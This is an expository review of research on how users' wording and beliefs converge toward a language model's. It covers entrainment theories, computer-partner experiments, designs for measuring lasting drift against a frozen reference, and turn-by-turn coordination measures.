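# Measuring how users' language and beliefs converge toward a language model over repeated use

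## Why people take up a partner's words, and whether they do so with machines

People who talk with each other come to talk more alike, which is called convergence. They borrow each other's words and sentence patterns, and sometimes they settle on one way of categorizing what they are discussing. When the partner is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, convergence means that the user's language, framing of issues or beliefs become more like the model's. Entrainment is a narrower term for a speaker taking up the partner's words or constructions during an exchange. Many psychologists call this "alignment", which is unrelated to what AI researchers mean by the word.

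A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text. After this stage, called pretraining, the model can continue a court judgment or a forum quarrel in the matching style, but it has no settled style of its own. The developers then train it further on example answers and on ratings of its output. This narrows the range of likely outputs and favours features that are rated highly, such as a certain length and courtesy, a way of laying out an argument, and particular words. Because a single trained model answers a great many people, the same habits appear in millions of conversations. Users can ask for a different style, but the default is recognisable and gives researchers a common target toward which many people might be moving, which ordinary conversation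 seldom provides.

Entrainment on its own is ordinary and mostly harmless. Someone who writes "utilise" to a chatbot because the chatbot did, but "use" to everybody else, has not changed much. Carry-over, which is convergence that lasts after the conversation ends, is the more serious possibility, and it might build up in people who use a model every day. Psychologists have several explanations of entrainment between people, which predict different amounts of carry-over.

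### Entrainment between people

In 1987 Simon Garrod and Anthony Anderson had pairs play a cooperative maze game in which the players took turns telling each other where they were. Players tended to describe their positions the way their partners did. If one said she was two along and four up, the other might say he was one along and five up; if she gave her position as B4, he gave his as A5. Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2010) point out in their review, *Linguistic alignment between people and computers*, that the players converged on a scheme rather than on particular words. They also came to interpret the scheme in the same way, for instance by counting from the bottom left corner. Players almost never negotiated the scheme or its interpretation, and those who explicitly agreed on a term often ended up using a different one.

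People also copy small points of their partner's grammar. When Willem Levelt and Stephanie Kelter telephoned Dutch shopkeepers to ask when they closed, the shopkeepers tended to include "at" in the answer if the question began with it, and to leave it out otherwise. Branigan's group later paired each volunteer with a confederate, who was secretly working from a script, and had the two describe picture cards to each other. After the confederate described someone giving a book *to* a swimmer, volunteers tended to use the same "to" construction for their own card, even when they repeated none of the confederate's nouns or verbs.

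Researchers disagree about how much shared thinking accompanies shared wording. In the maze, people who took up the coordinate scheme also took up a way of seeing the maze. People on opposite sides of a quarrel seem to sense this connection, so an advocate who uses "fetus" will not borrow "unborn child" from the other side. Martin Pickering and Garrod have argued that matching at one level, such as grammar, helps to produce matching at the others, up to a shared picture of the situation. But Garrod and Aileen Clark found schoolchildren who used the same word as their partner, meant different things by it, and misunderstood each other as a result. A user's vocabulary could therefore move toward a model's while her opinions stayed the same, so researchers interested in opinions have to measure them directly.

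### Three explanations, and what each would leave behind

Pickering and Garrod attribute this convergence to priming. To understand a word or construction, a listener has to activate the mental entry for it, and the activation takes time to fade. Until it does, she is more likely to use the same form when she speaks. *Why is conversation so easy?* describes these priming effects as automatic channels and argues that they explain why most people find conversation easier than giving a speech. Speakers in experiments very rarely notice that they have copied someone's phrasing, which is consistent with an automatic process. So is the finding that children entrain more than adults in some circumstances, perhaps because people learn to suppress the tendency as they grow up.

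If priming is lingering activation, its effect should fade soon after the partner leaves. Until it fades, it should show up with anyone the speaker talks to, since the mental entry for "couch" is equally active with each of them. Some psychologists instead attribute priming to implicit learning, in which each sentence a person understands slightly changes how she produces her own. Those changes could add up with exposure, so a daily user of a language model would drift under this explanation but not under the first. Evidence for long-lasting priming deserves some caution, though. *Divergence in Dialogue*, a study of priming in conversation, distinguishes structural priming, which works over short intervals between hearing a sentence and producing one, from claims that reading a few words can alter unrelated behaviour minutes later. Other researchers have questioned how reliable those claims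 are.

Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark proposed a more deliberate process in 1996. In their experiment one person, the director, described cards showing everyday objects so that another, the matcher, could put them in the right order. When the set held several shoes, "shoe" was ambiguous, so the pair settled on a name like "pennyloafer". Directors often kept saying "pennyloafer" even when a later set held only one shoe and "shoe" would have been enough. Brennan and Clark concluded that the pair had made a pact, a temporary agreement on how to think of that object. Pacts are specific to partners. Charles Metzing and Brennan later found that listeners had more trouble with a new name for a familiar object when it came from the person who had established the old name than from someone with whom they had no pact.

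On this account, very little should carry over to text that a person writes alone or for somebody else, because the agreement about words was only with the original partner. The words should return when that partner does. Someone who uses a language model every day might therefore resume a whole set of pacts each time she opens the chat window, and so write more and more like the model inside the conversation without any change in what she writes unaided. William Horton and Richard Gerrig have offered a simpler explanation of the same facts, in which the partner's presence reminds the speaker of the words used with that partner. If they are right, other reminders, such as the same task or the same screen, might also bring the words back.

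A third tradition explains convergence by social motives. Howard Giles and his co-workers developed accommodation theory, which holds that speakers move toward a partner's way of talking to win approval or show affiliation, and that power and group membership affect how far they go. Wade and Roberts (2020) describe this theory and the automatic account as the two main lines of research on convergence, and note that accommodation theory allows for more triggers, including stereotypes of how a certain kind of person speaks. Approval can also bring financial rewards, as Rick van Baaren and colleagues found when waitresses who repeated customers' orders word for word got larger tips than those who paraphrased them.

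People who adopt a partner's words to please that partner should stop when the partner is absent. Accommodation theory still allows one way for a model's language to carry over into users' other writing. If users come to see the model's prose as how competent professionals write, they may adopt it to please colleagues and teachers, even when they aren't using the model.

These three explanations are compatible, and Branigan and colleagues think more than one can apply in the same conversation. Counting repeated words doesn't show which explanation accounts for them. Telling the explanations apart requires an experiment that keeps the words the same and changes something else.

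### Machines as partners

Computers make good partners for such experiments because the experimenter can fix everything the partner does and vary only what the volunteer believes about it. In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person plays the part of the computer. In the reverse design, a program sends scripted messages, and the experimenters tell some volunteers that their partner is a program and others that it is a person typing in another room. If priming alone caused entrainment, both groups should entrain equally. If people entrained for social reasons, those who believed their partner was a computer should entrain equally or less, since there is no reason to think people rate a computer as socially superior to a person. More entrainment in this group would suggest that people entrain to be understood.

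In an early Wizard of Oz experiment, which Brennan reported in 1996, volunteers put queries to a database, and the supposed computer sometimes used a different term for something the volunteer had just named. Half of the time it openly questioned the volunteer's word and offered its own. The rest of the time it simply used its own word in the answer. Volunteers tended to switch to the computer's word after an open query, but they also switched 25% to 80% of the time, depending on the condition, when the word had only appeared in the answer. They kept using the new word after referring to several other things, though only within the session. The experiment showed that entrainment to a machine happens, but it had no human partner for comparison, so it could not show whether people entrain more or less to a machine than to a person.

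Branigan's group used a picture game to compare how often people adopt a word from a computer and from a person. Volunteers typed to an unseen partner, which was always a program, and the two took turns naming objects and picking out the picture the other had named. Each object had one name that nearly everybody preferred and one that was acceptable but unpopular, such as "bench" and "seat". In the more demanding of two experiments presented in 2004, volunteers first named the object twice, using the popular name as expected, and both times saw on the screen that the partner had chosen the right picture. Then the partner used the unpopular name. On the next turn, volunteers switched to the partner's word 67% of the time if they believed they were playing with a computer, and 15% of the time if they believed they were playing with a person.

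That is a large effect for a belief. Pre-tests had shown that people avoided these names more than 85% of the time, and the volunteers had just watched the partner understand the ordinary word twice. Priming must have been much the same in both groups, since both saw the same words on screen. Social motives should have led people to adopt more words from a partner they thought was human.

The group's 2003 experiment on grammar had more mixed results. Volunteers described events such as a pirate handing a cake to a sailor, just after their partner had described a different event using one of two constructions. When their verb differed from the partner's, volunteers copied the construction equally from a "computer" and a "human". When the verb was the same, they copied the "computer" more. Branigan and colleagues suggest that the repeated verb made people notice they had a choice of construction,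 and that beliefs about a partner affect only choices a speaker is at least dimly aware of. If so, users' beliefs about a language model are least likely to affect the constructions they pick up from it without noticing.

In a 2006 experiment by Jamie Pearson and colleagues, everyone knew that their partner was a computer, and the groups differed only in the start-up screen they saw. One screen read "Basic version", with a 1987 copyright date and an invented magazine review that praised the low price and noted the limited features. The other read "Advanced version: Professional edition", with a current date and an admiring review of its technology. The program then behaved identically for both groups and made no errors. Participants still rated the advanced system as more competent, and they adopted more of the basic system's words.

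Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2011), in *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment*, gave stronger evidence for both results with five experiments in typed and spoken dialogue. People tended to repeat their partner's word in all cases. The tendency was stronger when they believed the partner was a computer rather than a person, and stronger when the computer was described as less capable. However, *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire* (2023), a paper on measuring what users believe about machines they talk to, cites work with a similar design that found no effect of such beliefs on entrainment.

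Speech also adapts quickly. Sharon Oviatt and colleagues had children talk with animated characters whose synthetic voices differed in loudness and pausing. The children paused more with an "introverted" character and then less with an "extroverted" one, within the same conversation. This is mildly reassuring about carry-over, at least for pauses, because the children stopped following one partner's pattern as soon as they began talking with another.

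All of these people were volunteers in a study, whereas callers to Let's Go, a telephone system in Pittsburgh, were members of the public who needed bus information. Parent and Eskenazi (2010), in *Lexical entrainment of real users in the let's go spoken dialog system*, fitted a linear regression to a year of hand-transcribed calls and concluded that callers adapted their vocabulary to the system's. Because the subject of buses may lead both parties to use the same words, they also studied how callers' words changed after the system's own vocabulary changed, and found strong evidence of entrainment. Stoyanchev and Stent (2009), in *Concept Form Adaptation in Human-Computer Dialog*, looked at how Let's Go callers expressed times. Callers adapted to the form that the system used, and whether the system seemed to be adapting to them made a difference. Neither study shows whether callers talked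 differently after hanging up, but both show that entrainment to machines also occurs outside the laboratory, among people with a practical reason to make themselves understood.

### Why the partner's competence matters

If people reuse a computer's words because they doubt its abilities, they should also reuse the words of people whose command of the language they doubt. Cai, Sun and Zhao (2021), in *Interlocutor modelling in lexical alignment*, tested this in three online experiments with native speakers of Mandarin. The volunteers believed they were taking turns with another participant to name and match pictures, but they were hearing recordings, introduced as an adult native speaker, a child or an adult non-native speaker. Each volunteer had one partner in the first experiment and two in the others, either a child and an adult or a native and a non-native speaker. Volunteers reused names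 from the child or the non-native adult more often than names from the native adult. Cai and colleagues ruled out two other explanations, that the recordings differed in how memorable they were or in how fast the speech was.

Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, have since put the reasoning into mathematical form. A speaker wants to get across a message $m$ and is considering an utterance $u$. She estimates the probability that this partner will recover the right message from it, which by Bayes' rule is

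$$P(m \mid u) = \frac{P(u \mid m)\,P(m)}{\sum_{m'} P(u \mid m')\,P(m')}$$

Here $P(u \mid m)$ is how likely the message is to take the form $u$ for this partner, $P(m)$ is how likely the partner is to mean $m$, and the sum runs over all possible messages. The speaker then picks the utterance that best balances the partner's chance of recovering her message against the effort of producing it. A quantity that Wu and Cai call fidelity sets how closely forms and messages go together for that partner. When the speaker believes fidelity is high, she can say what comes naturally because most sensible wordings will be understood, but when she believes it is low, the partner may not recover her message and extra effort is worthwhile.

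The bench and seat example fits this scheme. A speaker who has just read "seat" from her partner has direct evidence that the partner knows that word for that object. She gains nothing by giving up her preferred word, "bench", if she thinks the partner would understand it equally well, but "seat" is the safe choice if she suspects that the partner is a crude program with a short list of permitted words.

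How much people adopt a human partner's words depends partly on what they learn during the exchange. Ivanova, Branigan and colleagues (2021), in *Lexical Alignment to Non-native Speakers*, found that people entrained more to a non-native speaker than to a native one when they had no evidence of how well the partner understood them, but equally to both when they had such evidence. In a second experiment, with speakers of Castilian Spanish, the partner's grammatical mistakes did not increase entrainment further, although mistakes are a clear sign of weaker command. The researchers suggest that people may also want to set an example of correct usage, which would make them less likely to copy their partner.

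With computers, the volunteers of the 2000s did not update in this way. They saw on the screen that "bench" had worked twice, and most still switched to "seat". Branigan and colleagues attributed this to uncertainty about which words a computer can be expected to recognize. People can assume that a foreigner who knows rare words also knows common ones, but a program built to talk about financial instruments might recognize "debenture" and not "chair". People therefore started with cautious assumptions about the machine and kept them. The 2010 review predicted that this would last until people had more experience with the technology or the technology improved.

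Beliefs about a partner's competence also affect whether people adopt the partner's way of describing things. In experiments by Y. Zhang and Cai that Wu and Cai describe, the partner consistently identified people in pictures by their appearance, calling a doctor "the white coat", for example. Volunteers picked up the habit and applied it to new pictures, calling a lawyer the one "wearing a tie". They did so more with a child or a non-native speaker than with a native adult. Picking up a general way of describing people, rather than a single word, is closer to what people worry about with framing.

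### Partners that are fluent

Both conditions in that 2010 prediction now hold. Few users of a current language model can believe that it knows "seat" but not "bench". Wu and Cai conclude that the extra entrainment toward computers came from beliefs that the systems were limited, so it should weaken as those beliefs do. The 67% from the picture game is a poor forecast of how often a user will adopt a chatbot's word. The 15% for a partner believed to be human may be closer, although that figure comes from a situation designed to discourage copying.

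Direct evidence is still scarce. Ostrand and Berger (2024) found almost no research on entrainment between people and language models. The finding most often contrasted with the older results is from H. Li, whose 2025 paper *Artificial influence* compared supposed AI and human partners in spoken dialogue. According to Wu and Cai, people copied the sentence structure of the same confederate less when they believed the confederate was artificial. Older studies had found more copying with computers, though inconsistently for sentence structure. Li's result is also hard to explain by priming alone, since the belief should then have made no difference. Priming could still explain it if people listen less closely to a machine, because priming requires attention to what the partner says. But this is a single finding about sentence structure in speech, too little to support a general rule. *What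 Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?*, a study of spoken dialogue in a second language, treats it as an open question whether human and AI partners give learners similar chances to pick up words and constructions.

People seem to pick up some habits from a partner regardless of who the partner is. In *Linguistic alignment of redundancy usage in human-human and human-computer interaction* (Dunn and Cai, 2025), people typed descriptions for a partner they believed was a computer or a person. The partner either always or never added an unnecessary detail, such as "the blue square" when there was only one square. Across three experiments, people took up the partner's habit to about the same degree in both cases. *Human Alignment* (Tanguy and colleagues, 2025) used a cooperative game in which people tried to arrive at the same word as a partner, either a language model or another human. People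 changed their strategy to suit the language model whether or not they knew what they were playing with. The partner's behaviour was enough to produce this change, whereas in the older experiments that behaviour never varied and the effect came from people's beliefs about the partner. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) reports that in real typed conversations, users have converged toward one company's models at rates broadly in line with those between people.

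A fluent model probably doesn't get the extra entrainment that clumsy machines used to get, only what any partner gets. But users may also copy it because they want to write like it, which was not true of clumsy machines. Two studies of typed dialogue cited by Wu and Cai found that people writing in a second language entrained more to a native speaker than to another non-native speaker, while native speakers did the opposite. Whether the partner was a native speaker seemed to matter more than whether the partner was more or less proficient than they were. The simplest explanation is that learners copy the people whose usage they want to acquire. Many users of language models are in much the same position because they regard the model as the better writer, and people who copy in order to learn intend to keep using what they copy.

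## Deciding what to measure and against what comparison

To find out whether users keep what they copy from a model, a researcher has to distinguish a lasting change in the users from four things easily mistaken for it.

### Five findings that are easy to confuse

Coordination is how much more often a speaker uses a feature, such as a word or a class of pronouns, when replying to turns that contain it than they usually do. Conversation logs are enough to measure it because they include both the model's turns and the user's replies. But they don't show whether the user keeps using the feature outside those conversations.

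Measuring carry-over requires a sample of users' language taken after they stop interacting with the model. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. When players described the pictures aloud during the game, they used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the other word 17% of the time. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures for a future human player, without the chatbot, and used its word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed the pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary. Most of the effect persisted without the chatbot, which counts against the view that people borrow words only to suit whoever they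 are talking to. But three minutes is a short delay, and the effect might not have lasted until the next day.

Drift is change across sessions in what a user says or believes when not using the model, beyond the change that would have happened anyway. Even a year of chat logs can't establish it, because the user wrote every message to the model. If she returns to terms that she and the model settled on in earlier sessions, that looks the same in the logs as a lasting change in her English. Measuring drift requires unaided samples from at least two dates, meaning text, speech or survey answers that the user produces with no model available.

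Homogenisation means that users become more like one another. It can happen without convergence toward the model, and convergence can happen without it. Suppose two users score 0.10 and 0.30 on a scale of likeness to the model, and a year later score 0.20 and 0.40. Both have converged toward the model, but they are as far apart on the scale as before. Conversely, a class that is taught one essay plan becomes more uniform without any model. To study homogenisation, researchers need to collect texts by many people on the same task and measure how much those people differ from one another.

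A user's text may also resemble the model's because the model wrote it. In the randomised trial in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with heavy use of a model formed a tight cluster apart from human essays. Essays by people who only asked the model for advice, or used it like a search engine, stayed closer to the human ones. The heavy users also rated their essays as less in their own voice, so they seem to have let the model choose the wording rather than learned a new way of writing.

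A model's revisions can make a person's writing look more like the model's even if the person hasn't changed. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had three current models revise 300 personal stories. All three cut first-person pronouns and used longer words and a more varied vocabulary, even when told only to "rewrite" the story. Such help is common; *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) surveyed 647 people and found that 45.7% had used generative AI within the past two weeks to write or edit messages to someone else. Researchers therefore can't treat emails, homework and forum posts as unaided samples unless they know how people wrote them. Unscripted speech is safer because, as Yakura and colleagues point out, a speaker can't paste a word into it. A researcher who needs written samples has to make sure that people write them without the model.

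The answer also depends on which feature the researcher measures. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, an analysis of 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong, found convergence in meaning in about 77% of them and divergence in language in about 57%. Reporting only one of these figures would mislead readers about the other.

### Drift as a difference between two changes

To measure drift, a researcher first needs something that stays still. A frozen reference is a fixed collection of a model's default output against which all of a user's samples are scored. Suppose a score of 0 means that a text is no more like the reference than ordinary human writing is, and 1 means that it is indistinguishable from the reference. (There are several formulas for such a score.) Let $\bar S_{U,1}$ and $\bar S_{U,2}$ be the average scores of users' unaided samples on the first and second dates,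 and $\bar S_{C,1}$ and $\bar S_{C,2}$ the averages for comparable people with less exposure to the model. Then

$$\text{drift} = (\bar S_{U,2} - \bar S_{U,1}) - (\bar S_{C,2} - \bar S_{C,1})$$

If users' scores rise from 0.20 to 0.32 while the comparison group's rise from 0.20 to 0.27, the drift attributable to use is $0.12 - 0.07 = 0.05$. A study without a comparison group would report 0.12, more than twice as much. The 0.07 might come from a year of schooling, a slightly more formal writing task on the second date, or wider changes in the language.

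Some of the 0.07 might also come from the model indirectly, through other people. In a simulation by Yakura and colleagues, a word favoured by one very well-connected source spread to people who had no direct contact with it. The subtraction removes any such indirect influence along with everything else the groups share. The 0.05 therefore estimates what a person's own use adds, and it may understate the model's total effect on the language of users and non-users.

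Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. It is valid under an assumption called parallel trends, which Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, write as

$$E[Y_2(0) - Y_1(0) \mid \text{users}] = E[Y_2(0) - Y_1(0) \mid \text{comparison}]$$

where $Y_t(0)$ is the score a person would have on date $t$ without using the model. In words, the users' average would have changed by as much as the comparison group's if they had never used it. The two groups don't have to start level, and starting level is no guarantee. Suppose that many of the users in the example had just begun jobs that involve formal reports, and would have reached 0.30 without any model. Their true drift would be 0.02.

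Whether the parallel trends assumption is plausible depends on why people start using the model. If they start because of a settled trait, such as a taste for formal prose, the subtraction still works as long as the trait affects their scores equally on both dates. If they start because of a temporary state, the subtraction can mislead. For example, a person who starts during an unusually sloppy month would probably have returned to tidier prose anyway, but the subtraction counts her recovery as drift. Ghanem and colleagues prove that if a researcher allows for every form of self-selection, parallel trends are guaranteed only when everyone's score without the model would have changed by the same amount. That condition is unrealistic because people's writing varies too much from one sample to the next.

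Researchers can't test the assumption directly because they can't observe what users would have written without the model. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) recommends comparing people who are alike in measured characteristics, plotting the difference between the groups over time to see whether they were already diverging, and reporting how well the conclusions hold up if the assumption is violated. The plot requires several unaided writing samples from before anyone in the study began using the model, and such samples are now difficult to get from adults who write for a living.

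### Which side moved

Measuring convergence requires a frozen reference because the gap between a user and the model in their own conversations can shrink when only the model changes. Suppose a user writes 10 marker words (words the model favours) per 10,000 words throughout the study. The model writes 40 per 10,000 in the first week, but it adapts to her plainer style and writes 15 by the tenth. The gap between them falls from 30 to 5, although her rate has stayed the same. Against a frozen reference with a rate of 40, the gap is 30 in both weeks.

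Models do adapt in this way. *Do language models accommodate their users?* compared sixteen models' continuations of existing dialogues with people's original replies, and the models often matched the style of the conversation more closely than the people had. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* analysed ChatGPT logs and found that the model's coordination on common nouns was more than three times the users'.

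The error can be large for opinions. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had people debate a controversial topic for at least ten minutes with a chatbot instructed to take the opposite side. The average gap between person and chatbot fell from 3.46 to 1.71 on a five-point scale, which could be mistaken for a large effect on the people. The chatbot moved by 1.20 points, while the people moved only 0.12 points more than a control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 62% of the conversations where the two sides converged, the chatbot moved more than the person. When the chatbot also had personal information about its opponent, both sides shifted somewhat more, though the people's shift was still not statistically significant.

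The control group in that experiment read a statement against their own view and could search the web, so the 0.12 is what conversation added to that. Comparison with a group that had read nothing might have given a different figure. Jiang and colleagues also counted the size of each change regardless of direction. By that count the control group moved 0.75 points, though some of those people may have moved away from the statement or just answered a little differently the second time. A measure of convergence has to be signed, so that movement away from the model is subtracted from movement toward it.

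### Choosing the reference

The best candidate for the reference is the model version that participants used, because they can hardly have learned a habit from it that it doesn't have. Yakura and colleagues scored words by how much more a model uses them than people do, based on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo. Those models strongly favoured "delve", but GPT-5 favours it much less. A researcher who scored a user's 2023 texts against GPT-5 could therefore miss that the user had picked up "delve". Replacing the reference halfway through a study would be worse, because users' scores could change even if their writing didn't. If a study spans several versions, the researcher can keep a fixed copy of each and score every sample against all of them.

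The company that makes the model affects the size of the change more than its direction. van Nuenen tracked 13 markers of style and found that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all moved each marker in the same direction, but the average shift ranged from 0.60 to 1.45 standard deviations across the models. A reference pooled from several models therefore suits studies of people who switch between products. A single-model reference suits a study meant to trace a change to its source, especially if the researcher also scores the samples against a rival model and finds less movement toward it.

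The prompts also need to be held constant, because asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the shifts in van Nuenen's study by about a third. The reference should be answers to standard requests in fresh conversations, without memory or personal instructions that would pull the model toward a particular user.

### Counting exposure

Many studies measure people's experience with a chatbot by asking how many months they have used it. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, object that this treats all "six-month users" as alike when their histories may have little in common. In about 140,000 chat sessions from 7,955 users, they found that people settled into their own ways of wording requests within a few sessions, then began to experiment again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They studied requests to a model rather than unaided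 writing, but if unaided language also changes mostly at the start, a study that recruits established users and follows them for a year will miss most of the change.

Counting the words of model output that a person has received measures use better than counting sessions, although she may not have read them all. For tools that suggest text as people type, accepted suggestions are the natural unit to count. Researchers can get these counts by recording use directly. *Safety Nudges* (2026) asked participants to keep to either ChatGPT or Claude for two weeks and to install a browser extension that sent their conversations to the researchers. An extension on a computer will not record what people do on their phones, so its count may be too low.

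When almost everyone has some exposure, researchers have to compare heavier with lighter users. Drift that rises steadily with exposure strengthens the case for a causal effect, but Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, show that this comparison requires a stronger assumption than ordinary parallel trends. It must also be true that the heavier users would have changed as much as the lighter users did if they had received the lighter dose. For example, light users might spend one hour a day with the model and drift by 0.02, while heavy users spend three hours and drift by 0.06. If the heavy users are impressionable people who would have drifted by 0.06 after one hour, the extra two hours had no effect, but a researcher comparing the groups would attribute 0.04 of drift to them. Checking how the groups were changing beforehand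 can't reveal this problem, because differences in how people respond to the model can't appear before they use it.

### Holding topic and genre constant

A user who stops asking about recipes and starts drafting grant applications will use longer words for reasons unrelated to the model. The cleanest way to control for this is to give everyone the same writing prompts in a rotated order, so that no prompt is tied to one date or group. However, people may write an assigned essay more carefully than their ordinary messages.

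Researchers who want to study ordinary writing can try to separate its wording from its subject. Zhu and colleagues used a dataset that divides each request into the task itself and the reusable phrasing around it, such as "could you please help me to". They kept only the first message of each conversation, written before the user had a reply to echo. These choices make people's phrasing habits comparable across tasks, but they discard most of what people wrote, including any longer passages that might show users adopting a model's way of building an argument.

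### Random assignment or observed use

Heavy users differ from light users before the model has had much chance to change them. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot during six months of 2024. Those who used it on more days wrote longer sentences and brought it more professional work, even in their early conversations. Individual users' messages became only 6–10% more complex over time, as measured by sentence length. Compared with this individual change, the change in the whole population was about three times as large, mostly because later arrivals wrote differently, and the differences between activity levels were about ten times as large. Hicke and Tomlinson did not measure likeness to the model, but a study of convergence that compared heavy with light users, or one year's users with the next year's, could mistake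 existing differences between people for the model's influence and overstate that influence by similar factors.

They also found that WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations used in both Zhu's study and *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, over-represents people who resemble Copilot's heaviest users. WildChat identifies people only by a hashed IP address, which can count two people as one or one person as two.

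Random assignment removes self-selection. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 992 people to one of three chatbots, two of them personalised, for a 15–20 minute conversation on a set topic on each of five days. This fixes the amount of use and the topics, and allows a fair comparison of the chatbots. The researchers attribute several changes to repeated exposure because they occurred in all the groups, but every participant used a chatbot. An experiment on drift also needs a group that thinks about the same topics over the same period without one, because those people might change too.

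Experiments that randomly assign people to use or avoid a chatbot are hard to run for long. Few people will agree to give up chatbots for a year, and those assigned to abstain may use one anyway. Researchers should still compare people by assigned group, because grouping them by actual use reintroduces self-selection. The only practical way to study years of exposure is to observe people who choose their own level of use, and this evidence is most convincing when a shorter randomised study has found the same kind of change.

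| Question | Suitable design | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Do users take up the model's words during a conversation? | Compare replies in logs with each user's usual rate | The topic leads both sides to the same words |
| Do the words outlast the conversation? | Randomise the model's wording, then take an unaided sample | The delay is too short to show lasting change |
| Does regular use change people's own language or beliefs? | Score repeated unaided samples against a frozen reference, with a less exposed comparison group | The groups would have changed at different rates anyway |
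| Does more exposure cause more drift? | Randomise the amount of use and log it | Without randomisation, heavier users may respond more strongly to the same dose |
| Are users becoming more alike? | Measure distances between many people's unaided samples on one task | A shared teacher, employer or fashion has the same effect |
| How much of what people send did the model write? | Record the writing process, or compare sent text with the same people's unaided samples | People use models outside the recorded software |
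| Did the user or the model close the gap between them? | Score each side separately against a frozen reference | The model's adaptation passes for the user's |

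## Measuring coordination turn by turn

*Coordinating Chaos* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2025) reviews 25 text-based measures of coordination in conversation. Most measure how similar two speakers are. Eight measure whether one speaker's use of a feature rises and falls with the other's, and only three measure whether the speakers grow more similar as the conversation goes on. A pair of speakers can score high on one kind of measure and low on another, which partly explains why studies of the same chat logs disagree.

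### Comparing a reply with the user's usual rate

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011), in *Chameleons in imagined conversations*, used the formula that most directly measures coordination. For a feature such as negation, let $a = 1$ if the model's turn contains the feature and $b = 1$ if the user's reply does. Then

$$\text{coordination} = P(b = 1 \mid a = 1) - P(b = 1)$$

Suppose a user replies to a model 200 times, and 70 of her replies contain a negation, such as "not" or "never". Her usual rate is 0.35. Of the model turns she replies to, 80 contain a negation, and 40 of her replies to those turns also contain one, a rate of 0.50. Her coordination on negation is $0.50 - 0.35 = +0.15$. A negative score would mean she uses negation less often than usual just after the model uses it.

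Reversing the roles gives a separate score for the model's replies to the user. Unlike a correlation, the formula also treats presence and absence differently. If one speaker only says "What?", the turn contains no article, but the other speaker has no reason to leave articles out of the answer.

Researchers usually apply the formula to classes of function words, such as articles, prepositions and pronouns, because people use them on any subject and rarely choose them deliberately. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee tested nine classes on 220,579 exchanges between film characters and found positive coordination on all nine. They left out any pair of characters with fewer than 10 cases in one of the relevant counts. Most chatbot conversations are too short to meet that minimum, so researchers have to pool them or use a method designed for small samples.

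The user's usual rate in this formula is her rate when talking to this partner. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues (2011) make this explicit in *Echoes of power*, since they wanted to know whether a speaker changes in the next reply. A user who adopts the model's style in her second message and keeps it up for the rest of the conversation will therefore score close to zero. They also average over speakers without weighting by how much each one talks, which in chat logs would keep a few heavy users from dominating the result.

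### Shared subjects and matching lengths

The +0.15 in the example could arise without any coordination. Suppose that 100 of the exchanges are about a broken program and 100 are about recipes. In the program exchanges, the model uses a negation in 80 turns and the user in 50 replies. Of those replies, 40 follow a model turn with a negation, which is the number expected by chance. In the recipe exchanges, the model never uses a negation and the user does so in 20 replies. The totals are still 80 turns, 70 replies and 40 overlaps, but within each subject the user's replies show no sign of depending on the model's negations.

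Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee tested whether a shared subject explained the score by skipping a turn. In conversations of at least five turns, they compared the fourth turn with the first instead of the third. Those two turns are probably still about the same subject, so if the subject explained the score, skipping should hardly have changed it. The score fell for every class of words, sometimes sharply. It also fell when they shuffled the order of each character's lines within a conversation. A score that barely changes under either test suggests that the subject is responsible.

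Length can mislead in the same way. A long turn is more likely to contain a negation than a short one, so if long answers draw long replies, the two sides will seem to coordinate on negation when they are only matching each other's length. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Understanding confounding effects in linguistic coordination*, controlled for such third factors with conditional mutual information:

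$$I(O; R \mid Z) = \sum_z p(z) \sum_{o,r} p(o, r \mid z) \log \frac{p(o, r \mid z)}{p(o \mid z)\, p(r \mid z)}$$

Here $O$ records whether the first speaker used the feature, $R$ whether the reply did, and $Z$ is the third factor, such as length. The result is zero if the first speaker's use doesn't help predict the reply among exchanges with the same $Z$. In the example, it would be zero if $Z$ were the subject. But it can't be negative, so it doesn't distinguish a user who follows the model from one who avoids its wording. These corrections can change a study's conclusion. According to Litterer and colleagues, work by Gao's group and by Xu and colleagues reversed earlier findings that linked coordination to power.

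### Scores that treat both speakers alike

Many psychologists use language style matching, which compares two speakers' overall rates. If $r_u$ is the share of the user's words that belong to some class and $r_m$ is the model's share, then

$$\text{LSM} = 1 - \frac{|r_u - r_m|}{r_u + r_m}$$

If articles make up 6% of the user's words and 8% of the model's, the score is $1 - 0.02/0.14 = 0.86$. Swapping the two rates also gives 0.86, so the score can't show whose language changed. If the pair's next conversation scores 1, the user may have risen to 8%, the model may have fallen to 6%, or both may have changed to 7%.

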